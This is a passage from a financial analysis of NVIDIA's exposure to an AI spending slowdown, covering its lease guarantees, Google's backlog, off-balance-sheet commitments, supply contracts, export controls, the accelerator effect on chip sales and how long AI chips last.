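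The guarantee takes effect in phases as the data centres become ready, with the first expected in fiscal 2029. NVIDIA's forecast of 75% growth in fiscal 2028 therefore probably depends very little on this site. A default would hurt later growth more, because NVIDIA would lose a buyer worth $150 billion or more every few years.

### Kress's defence and the critics' answer

NVIDIA's guarantees came to $108.5 billion in August, $105 billion of it for Ohio and the rest for AI cloud companies' leases. By 25 October they had reached $118 billion, according to IBTimes' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). That is slightly more than NVIDIA's revenue in the same quarter and 1.8 times its net income of $65.3 billion. NVIDIA would have to pay at most this amount, and only if its partners default and certain other conditions hold.

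Kress raised circular financing herself on the August call, Gerut reported, and said, "We see it differently." She argued that the leading AI labs have real customers and rapidly rising use, and that a shortage of compute limits their growth. She also said that outside lenders judge each deal on its merits, that NVIDIA isn't making loans, and that another customer can use the same equipment if one partner changes its plans.

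NVIDIA promises AI clouds that it will pay for a minimum share of a data centre's capacity if nobody else rents it. Suppose a centre has 100 racks of servers and NVIDIA guarantees the rent on 60. The bank can count on the rent from those 60, so it lends. If the AI cloud rents out 90 racks, NVIDIA pays nothing and takes a share of the income from the 30 above the minimum. Kress calls this being paid twice, since NVIDIA also sold the servers. If the AI cloud rents out only 40, NVIDIA pays for 20 unrented racks, probably at a time when its own chip sales are falling.

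Critics accept most of Kress's facts but say some customers could not buy so much without NVIDIA's help. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities, then the only Wall Street analyst telling investors to sell NVIDIA's shares, told Tully that "Nvidia is buying demand here." Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management said the customers NVIDIA was funding were getting weaker, and that its support allowed them to take on more debt. Perkins makes a similar point about the whole industry. He cites a study by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. It found that more than 55% of the investment in AI companies came from other AI companies.

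Lending to customers is an old, legal practice that is common among carmakers. Tully also distinguishes NVIDIA's deals from those of Nortel and Lucent, two telecoms suppliers that lent heavily to weak customers in the 1990s. Those customers piled up equipment they weren't using, whereas AI companies are short of compute.

Kress's argument that equipment can be moved to another customer is persuasive if one lab fails. If OpenAI kept losing business to Anthropic, Anthropic or a hyperscaler might take over the Ohio site. Her argument is much less persuasive if the whole industry cuts back, because the site would be worth least just when NVIDIA had to make good on its value.

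Lenders noticed the risk in July, when press reports said that NVIDIA might guarantee as much as $250 billion in Ohio. The yearly cost of insuring $10 million of NVIDIA's debt against default rose from $40,000 to $82,000, according to Birmingham's figures, which is still low for any company.

Kress now says NVIDIA will remain selective about such deals, and in August she said it would focus on exceptional sites with lasting demand. But the recent figures don't suggest much restraint. If the Ohio cap is still $105 billion, NVIDIA's other guarantees rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in one quarter. NVIDIA also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts in Ohio. At the same amount per gigawatt, that would add $94 billion and bring total guarantees to about $212 billion.

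The labs NVIDIA is helping to finance matter more to its revenue than the guarantees do. Kress expects AI labs to account for about a quarter of next year's business, which would be roughly $185 billion of $740 billion. If nobody else bought the chips, losing half of that revenue would cut NVIDIA's fiscal 2028 growth from 75% to 53%, and losing all of it would cut growth to 31%.

### Alleged sales to China

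Some of NVIDIA's sales may also depend on weak enforcement of American export controls, as the short seller Culper Research alleges. NVIDIA says permitted shipments of its older Hopper chips to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the July quarter.

If the allegation is true, those sales would be vulnerable to governments rather than to a loss of confidence in AI.

### Google's backlog and guarantees

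Google has made similar arrangements, although they put a smaller part of its business at risk. Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog equals about four and a half years of Google Cloud's revenue at the current rate. If the customers can pay, the backlog looks like excellent protection against a shortfall.

One contract in the backlog resembles NVIDIA's deals. Rijo found that $16.8 billion of the backlog comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. If Google controlled Crux AI, accounting rules would exclude sales between the two companies from Google's revenue. Because Google doesn't control it, Crux AI's payments can count as revenue, even though Google's investment may help fund them. But the contract is only 3% of the backlog.

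AI labs are a larger concern. Anthropic buys services from Google Cloud, competes with Google's Gemini models and is partly owned by Alphabet. Alphabet has recorded gains when its stake rose in value, so a crisis at Anthropic could reduce Alphabet's sales and investment income at the same time. Anthropic currently looks well able to pay.

The table shows how much Google could lose, depending on how much of the backlog AI labs owe. It assumes that Google would receive the backlog evenly over five years, that the labs fail to pay half of what they owe, and that Google can't rent the capacity to anyone else. The percentages show the loss as a share of current annualised revenue.

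| Share of backlog owed by AI labs | Revenue lost per year | Share of Cloud's revenue | Share of Alphabet's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $11bn | 9% | 2% |
| 40% | $23bn | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | $34bn | 28% | 7% |

Losses like these could stop Cloud's growth for a year or more. Alphabet as a whole could probably still grow, since the rest of its business has been growing by about 10% a year.

According to Rijo's account of the filing, Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centres and power equipment. If the tenants of those data centres stop paying, Alphabet has to pay instead. That is nearly as much as NVIDIA has guaranteed, although Alphabet's revenue is slightly larger and much less dependent on AI. Like NVIDIA, Alphabet could have to make these payments in the same year that its AI customers cancel orders. The payments would reduce its profit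 and cash, but not its revenue.

### Commitments that companies don't record as debt

A company that borrows $10 billion to build a data centre reports a debt of $10 billion. If it instead promises to rent the data centre for 20 years, another party can borrow the money, using that promise as security. Under American accounting rules, the tenant doesn't record the lease on its balance sheet until it can start using the building.

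Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is a well-known example. Lichtenberg writes that Meta set up a joint venture, 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, to keep the full $27 billion of debt off its balance sheet. Perkins adds that Meta backed the debt with a 20-year commitment but split the lease into five four-year terms, so that only a small part of the obligation appears in its accounts.

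In November, the ECB estimated that eight companies had more than $4 trillion of these commitments in the second quarter of 2026, well above the liabilities they did record. The eight were Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic. A day before the ECB's estimate, the Federal Reserve had counted more than $3 trillion at seven large technology companies. Its total included leases that had not begun and *take-or-pay* contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. The two totals overlap, so they can't be added together.

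The ECB's $4 trillion figure may also count some of the same demand more than once. If Anthropic promises to rent compute from Google, Google promises to buy chips from Broadcom, and Broadcom promises to buy parts from its suppliers, all three commitments are real, but they depend on the same users. If those users don't use as much AI as expected, all three companies could have trouble at once.

The ECB sees several resemblances to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, including the hidden commitments, credit ratings that bond investors may not trust, loans that could outlast the equipment they paid for, and borrowing outside the banks. It also says that circular deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider". If NVIDIA's help lets a customer order more chips, investors may mistake the extra orders for independent demand, and other companies may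 build to meet it.

The ECB has not shown that most AI demand is artificial. It says the money is hard to follow because AI companies own shares in one another and have promised to buy from and finance one another.

### How much revenue would justify the spending

In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published a calculation called "AI's $600B Question". He started with NVIDIA's expected annual rate of data-centre sales by the end of that year, about $150 billion. He doubled it to $300 billion because chips are about half the cost of owning and running a data centre. Then he doubled it again because companies that sell AI services need to keep about half their revenue after paying for compute. That gave $600 billion in required annual revenue, and he estimated that the industry was about $500 billion short.

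The same method gives a much larger answer now. NVIDIA's data-centre sales are running at $430 billion a year, so the industry would need about $1.7 trillion a year. If NVIDIA meets its forecast for fiscal 2028 and data centres keep their share of its sales, the figure will be about $2.75 trillion. That is within the $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion a year that Perkins takes from other studies for 2030.

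Cahn's method exaggerates how soon the revenue has to arrive. Chips bought this year can earn revenue for several years, and the industry bought far fewer chips in earlier years. If chips last five years and purchases double every year, the revenue needed this year would be about 39% of Cahn's figure, or around $670 billion. That is still more than three times the $180 billion to $215 billion of current AI revenue that Perkins's numbers imply.

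A fuller calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose the industry spends $1 trillion a year for five years, 60% of it on servers that last five years and 40% on buildings and other equipment that last 20. Suppose also that investors want a 10% annual return on the part of the investment that hasn't yet depreciated. The running costs are a guess.

| What compute has to earn in the fifth year | Amount |
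|---|---|
| Wear on servers | $600bn |
| Wear on buildings and other equipment | $100bn |
| 10% return on the remaining value of $3.25tn | $325bn |
| Electricity, staff and repairs | $175bn |
| **Total** | **$1.2tn** |

If the companies selling AI services spend half their revenue on compute, they need $2.4 trillion from customers.

The $2.4 trillion total would be much lower under other reasonable assumptions. If competition kept margins low and AI companies spent three-quarters of their revenue on compute, they would need $1.6 trillion in revenue. If servers lasted eight years, they would need about $2.1 trillion. If a quarter of the compute improved search, advertising and other existing products, AI services would need to bring in $1.8 trillion. With all three changes, the requirement would fall to about $1 trillion.

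Going from about $200 billion today to $2.4 trillion in four years would take growth of 86% a year, while reaching $1 trillion would take about 50%. Growth of 50% a year is still very fast, but OpenAI recently grew by nearly that much in a single quarter, so it is far from impossible for the industry. Perkins is right that the spending requires exceptional growth, but his 14-fold increase is near the high end of what the industry needs.

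Owners may keep their data centres running even if revenue falls short of the target. They have already paid for the servers, so they can gain by running them whenever the income covers electricity, staff and repairs. In the example, covering these costs takes $175 billion a year, or $350 billion from AI customers, much less than the $2.4 trillion needed for a 10% return. If revenue fell between $350 billion and $2.4 trillion, people could use more tokens every year and Google could keep renting out its machines, while the owners earned too little to order new chips from NVIDIA.

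## Whether the compute shortage protects chip sales

While chips are scarce, NVIDIA can sell the chips from a cancelled order to another customer who is waiting. How many cancellations it could absorb without selling less depends on how far demand exceeds what it can deliver.

Suppose customers want 130 units and NVIDIA can make 100. Demand can fall by 30 units, or 23%, before sales fall. The shortage protects sales less as supply grows. If NVIDIA's suppliers raised output to 120 units, demand could fall by only 10 units, or 8%, before chips went unsold.

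For every $100 of chips that customers are buying this year, they forecast buying $200 next year, and NVIDIA expects to deliver $175. NVIDIA's own figures therefore imply that customers could cut their plans by only 12.5% before its expected sales fell. A larger cut would slow NVIDIA's growth, but if the forecasts are accurate, customers would have to halve their plans before revenue stopped growing.

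### Orders that customers may not need

Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need. Suppose customers need 100 units in total but expect NVIDIA to fill about 77% of each order. They order 130 and receive 100. NVIDIA sees the same orders as in a real shortage, but it has no unmet demand to support sales if customers need fewer chips. Once customers trust that they can get chips promptly, they go back to ordering 100, and the backlog disappears even though no one is using less AI.

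If customers' forecasts are only 14% above their real needs, real demand next year is $175, the same as supply, which leaves no unmet demand to protect NVIDIA's sales. The table shows what NVIDIA's fiscal 2028 growth would be if real demand then fell, with prices and supply unchanged.

| Fall in real demand | Growth if forecasts are accurate | Growth if forecasts are 14% too high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
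| 10% | 75% | 58% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 30% | 40% | 23% |
| 50% | 0% | −13% |

NVIDIA has some defence against inflated orders. 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026; roughly, "NVIDIA's earnings call"), which includes a Chinese translation of the November call, reports that NVIDIA gives priority to customers with ready sites and funding in place. A customer with nowhere to put extra racks therefore gains little by asking for them. Management also considered customers' sites and finances when it set the 75% forecast, so it has presumably discounted some of their requests.

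Customers seem to be using the chips they have already received. Kerravala reported that hyperscalers got Vera Rubin running in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell. Kress says NVIDIA's equipment is fully occupied at every hyperscaler and AI cloud it serves. That is good evidence against hoarding so far, but it can't show whether customers will need everything they want for 2027. The doubling in demand came from their forecasts, which are much easier to revise than signed orders.

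In May 2025, Kress described customers' commitments as "firm", according to a transcript on VectorShift. But NVIDIA might still let a large customer postpone a delivery to keep that customer's business in later years.

NVIDIA has also made it easier to order early. According to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, the average time to collect payment rose from 45 days to 60 in one quarter because NVIDIA gave certain customers with strong credit longer to pay on large agreements. A seller with a long queue of buyers could normally ask for faster payment. These customers can probably pay, but the easier terms lower the cost of ordering more than they need.

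AI labs can also cause over-ordering. A lab worried about a shortage might reserve capacity from several cloud providers, each of which then orders chips. Kress said that the cloud industry's backlog had grown from $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in three months. The backlog consists of signed contracts, so a lab that reserved too much would still owe the money, but the cloud providers might not collect all of it if the lab were in financial trouble.

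Customers have probably inflated their forecasts somewhat, as buyers tend to do in a shortage, so the real cushion is likely smaller than 12.5%.

### What limits supply

Kress expects supply to stay tight through at least fiscal 2028, but the shortages behind this probably won't all end together.

Memory is the most pressing shortage. A GPU needs very fast memory beside it to hold the model's numbers while it works, and NVIDIA relies on three major suppliers for it. Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices had risen more than NVIDIA expected and would keep rising into next year, according to Manufacturing Dive. The shortage has spread well beyond AI, and high memory prices slowed consumer PC sales in the July quarter. NVIDIA has not said when it expects the shortage to ease, but it has committed to large purchases for fiscal 2029.

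Advanced *packaging* is another bottleneck. This step joins a GPU and its memory into a single unit and mounts them on a *substrate*. The substrate is a small, dense circuit board that connects them to the rest of the machine. NVIDIA (2026) announced in November that Amkor and SPIL were adding packaging capacity. Kinsus, a Taiwanese manufacturer, plans to expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to NVIDIA more than 3.5-fold. It expects to start production in the second half of 2027 and aims to have the additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028.

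Power and building sites take longer to secure. Huang says developers often have to arrange them two or three years ahead, so a project that starts now might not open until late 2028 or 2029. Delays from local opposition are harder to predict. If voters reject a site, as they did in many places in November, the developer may have to start over somewhere else.

A memory shortage protects NVIDIA because customers with finished buildings queue for its chips. A power shortage doesn't protect it in the same way, because customers may not have buildings ready for the chips. If customers have room and electricity for 100 units and NVIDIA can make 120, it has 20 left over, however much compute AI users want. The queue for NVIDIA's chips could therefore disappear while the wider compute shortage continued.

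NVIDIA seems to be preparing for this. In its commentary, the company calls securing land, power and buildings the "next critical phase" of the build-out, and it has guaranteed leases to help customers get them. Scarce power may also encourage customers to buy NVIDIA's newest systems, since they want as much computing as possible from a fixed supply of electricity.

The shortage is likely to protect chip sales better in fiscal 2028 than in fiscal 2029. NVIDIA's suppliers should have more capacity by the second half of 2028, and customers will have had time to reconsider their plans. If the boom ended in early 2028, as in Perkins's scenario, new factories would be starting up just as orders fell.

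### Rents for NVIDIA's chips

Rents are a useful check on how scarce chips are because tenants pay for compute they can use now, whereas orders reflect plans for the future. Tenants bid against one another when chips are short, but owners with idle chips have reason to accept any rent that covers electricity and other running costs.

Rents for old chips are especially informative because they normally fall as new chips do the same work more cheaply. If rents rise instead, customers probably can't get enough new chips, or have found more valuable uses for old ones.

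NVIDIA described a tight market in both 2025 and 2026. According to a summary on VectorShift of its November 2025 call, customers were fully using its Blewell, Hopper and Ampere chips, even though Ampere dates from 2020. A year later, Kress said that rents were rising for every generation of chip. Some customers renewing multiyear Hopper agreements were paying up to twice the original price, and rents for the B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, had risen more than 60% since its launch.

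If an AI cloud had rented out a Hopper chip for $2 an hour and expected only $1 an hour after the contract ended, renewing at double the original price would bring in $4, four times what it had planned for. Few owners may have done that well, since "up to twice" describes the best renewals and Kress gave no average. NVIDIA also has an interest in making old chips look valuable, because that helps its customers borrow against them.

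Contract rents can be slow to reflect a change in the market because a tenant may accept a high price to avoid moving its work, and a multiyear rent reflects what both sides expect for years ahead. Hourly rents should react sooner because tenants can leave at any time, although a few owners filling or emptying their data centres could cause a sharp move in one month. Higher equipment costs may also explain some of the increase in B300 rents.

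The rise in rents is harder to explain given that, according to Kress, token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. A chip would have to produce about 2.5 times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue as before. Better software and smaller models could account for much of that increase. Kress's explanation is that cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them, which increased demand for compute.

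Some companies that rent compute may be paying more for it than their revenue justifies. An AI lab can bid up rents with investors' money as easily as with revenue. High rents are therefore good evidence that compute is scarce, but much weaker evidence that users will pay enough to cover those rents.

Google Cloud rents out both NVIDIA's chips and TPUs, so it benefits from higher rents. If the shortage ended, Google would earn less per chip as contracts came up for renewal, but it could buy equipment more cheaply. NVIDIA would have to sell its chips for less without that offsetting saving, and it might sell fewer of them.

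### NVIDIA's supply commitments

NVIDIA secures scarce parts by promising to buy them years ahead. *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a summary of that filing, puts the company's commitments for supply and manufacturing capacity at $50.3 billion. These commitments rose to $119 billion in April 2026, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Memory accounted for most of the increase between April and July. The total is $540 billion including commitments to customers, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

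NVIDIA's commentary shows when the $279 billion it had promised by July falls due.

| Fiscal year | Supply and capacity commitments |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92bn |
| 2028 | $87bn |
| 2029 | $88bn |
| 2030 and later | $12bn |

NVIDIA's full filing for the October quarter should show when the other $111 billion is due, but the filing was late. EconoTimes reported on 1 December that NVIDIA had nearly completed it.

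Whether $390 billion in commitments is too much depends on how fast NVIDIA grows. In the October quarter, its cost of revenue (the direct cost of the products it sold) was about $29 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than three years of costs. If revenue reached $740 billion in fiscal 2028 with a gross margin of 72% to 73%, they would cover slightly less than two years. These comparisons are rough because NVIDIA also has direct costs outside these agreements, but they show how commitments that are sensible for a growing company could leave it with a large surplus if growth stopped.

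The commitments could also help NVIDIA against competitors. Google and other chip designers need memory too, and they can't buy what suppliers have already reserved for NVIDIA. This advantage lasts only while memory is scarce. If the price of memory fell, competitors could buy it for less than NVIDIA had agreed to pay.

NVIDIA has already had to write off orders for products it couldn't sell. On 9 April 2025, the United States imposed new export controls on the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for China. NVIDIA recorded a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for excess stock and purchase obligations, so it evidently expected to pay for some supplies it no longer needed. The charge reduced its gross margin for the quarter from roughly 71% to about 61%. NVIDIA reversed only $180 million of the charge in the following quarter.

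Even when business was booming, NVIDIA expected to lose money on some of its commitments. By October 2025, it had set aside $2.77 billion for excess purchase obligations, or 5.5% of its supply commitments at the time. The same share of $390 billion would be about $21 billion.

A serious downturn could cost much more. If NVIDIA had to pay for 20% of its current commitments and could neither use nor resell the parts, it would lose $78 billion, about as much as its operating income for the October quarter ($77.5 billion). The company could survive such a loss, which would reduce its profit rather than its revenue. It might reduce the loss by postponing deliveries or reselling memory, which has more potential buyers than the H20 did. But memory prices would probably be low if the whole AI industry were cutting back.

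The purchase commitments could reduce revenue by leading NVIDIA to cut prices. NVIDIA has to pay for the parts whether it uses them or not, so it has a strong reason to turn them into products and sell them. Suppose a system normally sells for $100 and contains $25 of parts that NVIDIA has already promised to buy. Selling it for $60 would be far better than leaving the parts unused. NVIDIA could then ship as many systems as before, but its revenue from them would fall by 40%.

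NVIDIA might also have to act quickly, because it introduces new hardware almost every year and each new generation makes unsold stock of the old one less valuable. Its inventory rose from $25.8 billion to $31.6 billion in the July quarter as it prepared to launch Vera Rubin. That increase was small next to its sales, but a delay or a sudden drop in orders could leave it with a lot of ageing equipment.

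### Export controls

Governments can reduce NVIDIA's sales even if AI meets every commercial expectation. Huang estimated in November 2025 that China could be a market of about $50 billion a year for NVIDIA's data-centre products. That is about 12% of the company's expected revenue for fiscal 2027. NVIDIA sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter to October 2025, after large orders did not arrive, according to the VectorShift summary.

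NVIDIA now excludes sales of data-centre computing products to China from its quarterly forecasts, so continued restrictions on direct sales would do little harm to those forecasts. An agreement to reopen the market could add revenue. But the missing H20 orders suggest that Chinese customers might not buy as much as Huang expects, even if both governments allowed the sales.

Newer controls also affect sales outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. NVIDIA's board has set up a committee to oversee export controls and national security, and Huang is due to appear before Congress over Megaspeed, the reseller at the centre of the smuggling allegations.

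Kress said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply despite the new controls. If the controls bar a customer from buying certain chips, NVIDIA can offer them to the next customer in the queue. It could not easily do this with the H20 because it had designed that chip for a single market.

Export controls would reduce NVIDIA's sales more if the chip shortage eased. If customers wanted 130 units and NVIDIA could make 100, it would still sell all 100 after a rule blocked 10 units of demand. If customers wanted only 105, the same rule would cut demand to 95 and leave NVIDIA with five units it couldn't sell.

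## How slower growth in compute changes chip sales

Once customers can get all the chips they want, NVIDIA's sales will depend on how quickly they add compute. Their chip purchases in any year equal the growth of their installed base plus replacements for old chips.

This makes chip sales much more volatile than AI use, an effect economists call the *accelerator*. If companies need equipment in proportion to what they produce, a modest change in how fast production grows can cause a large change in equipment orders.

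### The accelerator in numbers

If an installed base of 100 units doubles in a year while 20 of the original units retire, the owners buy 120 units, 100 to expand and 20 as replacements. They start the next year with 200 units, and a fifth of those retire.

| Growth of the base in the second year | Bought to expand | Bought as replacements | Total | Change from 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 40 | 240 | +100% |
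| 50% | 100 | 40 | 140 | +17% |
| 40% | 80 | 40 | 120 | 0% |
| 25% | 50 | 40 | 90 | −25% |
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 | −67% |

At 25% growth, AI users would have a quarter more compute than the year before, while chipmakers sold a quarter less.

The general formula uses *g0* and *g1* for the growth of the base in the two years and *d* for the share that retires each year:

*growth in purchases = (1 + g0)(g1 + d) ÷ (g0 + d) − 1*

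First-year purchases are (*g0* + *d*) times the starting base. Second-year purchases are (*g1* + *d*) times a base that is (1 + *g0*) times as large. Dividing second-year purchases by first-year purchases gives the formula.

Purchases stay level if *g1* equals *g0*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 + *g0*). With a fifth retiring, a base that doubled must then grow 40%, as in the table, and a base that tripled must grow 53%. So the faster compute has been growing, the faster it must keep growing to prevent a fall in chip sales.

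When the installed base of compute grows at a steady rate, chip purchases grow at the same rate, but slower growth hurts sales. This is close to the "second derivative problem" that Perkins described, though buyers don't have to run out of money for it to happen. They would also order fewer chips if they just wanted to expand more slowly.

### A young installed base

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. It measures compute by the peak speed of the chips, so a chip that is twice as fast counts double.

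Growth this fast leaves few old chips to replace. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years' shipments would make up a large majority of all compute even if chips lasted forever. The next table shows the share of the installed base that would retire in the coming year if purchases had grown at a constant rate and every chip served for the same number of years.

| Past growth in purchases | Three-year life | Five-year life | Eight-year life |
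|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Doubling every year | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Tripling every year | 8% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

The 20% replacement rate in the worked example fits an installed base that has stopped growing. It is much too high for today's growing base, so replacement demand would protect NVIDIA very little in the first years of a slowdown. That demand would increase later as chips from the boom aged, but chips bought in 2026 wouldn't be five years old until 2031.

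Most of the hyperscalers' spending also appears to go on growth, judging by their accounts. 李佳 (2026), in an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, put the combined capital expenditure of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at about $750 billion this year and their annual depreciation at about $116 billion. Matching that depreciation would take only about 15% of their current spending. Depreciation will rise quickly as new data centres open, so the ratio exaggerates how far spending could fall over the long term.

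### Cheaper compute

The calculations so far have counted units of compute, but NVIDIA's revenue also depends on the price of each unit, which has been falling. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. The price of a given amount of compute has therefore fallen by about a third a year.

The following table applies this to 2027. It assumes that the base triples in 2026, owners retire 5% of it each year, and a dollar buys 49% more compute in 2027.

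| Growth of world compute in 2027 | Change in compute bought | Change in spending on chips |
|---|---|---|
| 200% | +200% | +101% |
| 150% | +127% | +52% |
| 100% | +54% | +3% |
| 50% | −20% | −46% |
| 25% | −56% | −71% |
| 0% | −93% | −95% |

The world could double its AI compute in 2027 while spending almost the same amount on chips as in 2026. For spending to grow 75%, the rate NVIDIA forecasts for its revenue in fiscal 2028, compute would have to grow about 2.7-fold, only slightly slower than Epoch AI expected for 2026. On these assumptions, the forecast leaves little room for compute growth to slow, though NVIDIA could meet it with less growth if it raised prices or took sales from competitors.

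Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the 49% runs from 36% to 66%. If compute doubled in 2027, spending would rise 13% at the low end of that range and fall 7% at the high end. The improvement has been uneven, with hardly any until mid-2024 and then a jump when NVIDIA's Blackwell chips arrived. Epoch AI also uses the speeds on chips' specification sheets, which can differ considerably from the speeds customers get in practice.

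NVIDIA could offset part of the fall in price by continuing to charge more for faster chips, though it probably couldn't do this in a slump.

### More AI with lower chip sales

A chipmaker's sales can shrink for years while AI use grows. If spending on chips stayed flat from 2026 to 2029 and the other assumptions held, the installed base of compute would still grow about 5.5-fold. Even if spending fell by a quarter in 2027, the base would grow by 71% that year. Epoch AI also said in its May article that the stock of compute could keep growing for years if spending stayed flat.

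AI use could grow faster still, because the same compute can do more work as software and chip designs improve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could do about 77% more of this work than a year earlier.

In the long run, spending on chips grows only if the installed base of compute grows faster than performance per dollar. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, the installed base has to grow by 49% a year for spending to stay level. If its growth settled at 25% a year, spending would fall by about 16% a year.

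Google's TPUs could make a slowdown worse for NVIDIA. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of TPUs shipped by Broadcom, which helps Google produce them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Suppose customers buy 120 units of compute, 90 from NVIDIA and 30 in TPUs. If total purchases stay at 120 but TPUs rise to 45, NVIDIA's sales fall to 75, a 17% drop. When the market was doubling, NVIDIA could lose that much market share and still grow.

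### How long AI chips last

Chips may wear out or become outdated sooner than these calculations assume, which would give NVIDIA more replacement sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts their typical life at three to six years, but opinions differ widely, partly because people define a chip's life differently.

To calculate depreciation, companies have to estimate how long a server will stay in use. Choosing six years instead of three halves the yearly charge and raises reported profit in the early years, although the company has paid the same amount for the machine.

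Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all lengthened their estimates of how long their servers last from three or four years to six between 2017 and 2024, according to theCUBE Research. In 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate to five years, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. Hudson Labs, which collects such changes from company filings, reports that they reduced Amazon's 2025 net income by $1.0 billion and increased Meta's by $2.59 billion.

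Amazon also retired some equipment early and recorded charges of about $920 million for this in the last quarter of 2024, according to a filing quoted in Behind the Balance Sheet, a newsletter on company accounts. Amazon attributed both the early retirements and the shorter estimate to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Meta reached the opposite conclusion about its own servers at almost the same time, so the pace of AI evidently doesn't by itself determine how long companies expect their servers to last.

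Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks the estimated lifespans are far too long. According to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), he expects the largest technology companies to understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied in November that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal thinks the continued use of old chips doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment earns enough.

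Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds the estimates reasonable but criticises the accounting rules. American rules don't require a company to depreciate parts with different lives separately. When a company changes its estimate of how long an asset will last, it adjusts only future charges. For example, a $60 server with a six-year life costs $10 a year. If the owner decides after three years that it will last only five in total, it spreads the remaining $30 over two years and records $15 a year. Cooper warns that both rules can make depreciation a poor guide to future spending, so analysts can't read NVIDIA's replacement sales directly from its customers' accounts.

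Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates instead uses an economic definition, under which a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its depreciation and the cost of the capital invested in it (Fortune, 2026). He believes AI chips reach that point well before the five or six years in the accounts.

That could be true without leading to many new orders. If a chip earns $8,000 a year, costs $2,000 to run and has $7,000 of depreciation and capital costs, it loses $1,000 by Brightman's measure. But its owner has already paid for it, so they gain $6,000 a year by leaving it on.

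Chips seem to last longer physically than most accounts assume. Google Cloud shut down its last NVIDIA P100 chips in September 2026 after nine years, according to Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026). Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. Zeoli also cites an American research cluster whose operators replaced only 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its newer H100s a year. The H100 figure is based on just 146 days of use, so it is weak evidence of how those chips will age. The retirement dates may also overstate how long most chips stayed in use, because a cloud provider can keep a few old ones for customers who need them long after removing most of the others.

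Rents are also high enough to keep old chips in service. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rents had risen about 30% this year, and Kress has said that rents are rising even for older generations. While this lasts, owners have good reason to keep old chips and buy new ones. If rents collapsed because there was too much compute, owners would switch off their least efficient chips sooner, but they might not replace them.

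The evidence so far suggests that chips stay useful for five years or more during a shortage. This helps companies that own chips and borrow against them, but means fewer replacement sales for NVIDIA. If chips have shorter useful lives, as Burry and Brightman argue, NVIDIA would get those sales sooner, but from customers whose earlier purchases had turned out to be worse investments than they expected.

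### Replacing chips that still work

An owner might replace a working chip if a new one is good enough. The owner should compare the full cost of the new chip with the cost of running the old one, because it can't recover what it paid for the old one except by selling it.

Say the old chip's full cost was $1.20 per million tokens, of which 30 cents is for electricity and upkeep. A new chip with half the full cost would not be worth buying as a replacement, because its 60 cents is more than the 30 cents it takes to keep running the old one. If the new chip's full cost were a tenth of the old chip's, or 12 cents, the owner would save money by scrapping the old chip.

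NVIDIA says its improvements are that large. When it reported its results for fiscal 2026 (Nvidia, 2026), Huang said that Grace Blackwell had reduced the cost per token by an order of magnitude, and Kress has since said that Vera Rubin's cost per token is one thirty-fifth of Blackwell Ultra's. Rising rents for old chips suggest that customers don't usually get improvements on this scale, or that they need so much compute that they keep their old chips anyway. In either case, early replacement doesn't seem to be a large part of NVIDIA's sales yet.

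How much NVIDIA would earn from replacing old chips depends on what the customer wants to keep constant. At 49% more performance per dollar each year, a customer who wants to keep the same amount of compute could replace chips that cost $100 five years ago with about $14 of new ones.

A customer could instead install enough new chips to use the same amount of electricity as before, which would give it much more compute. By Kress's figures, NVIDIA could earn about $40 billion from replacing a gigawatt of Hopper chips with Vera Rubin, compared with $18 billion from the original Hopper sale. The customer would do this only if it could sell the additional compute. Early replacement could therefore add a lot to NVIDIA's sales while demand for AI is strong and power is scarce, but much less in a shortfall, when owners already have more compute than they can sell.

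### Slowing down gradually

The accelerator effect reduces chip sales most when growth in compute slows suddenly. The table below again uses the installed base that doubles in the first year, with a fifth retiring each year, and compares two ways of slowing to 25% growth.

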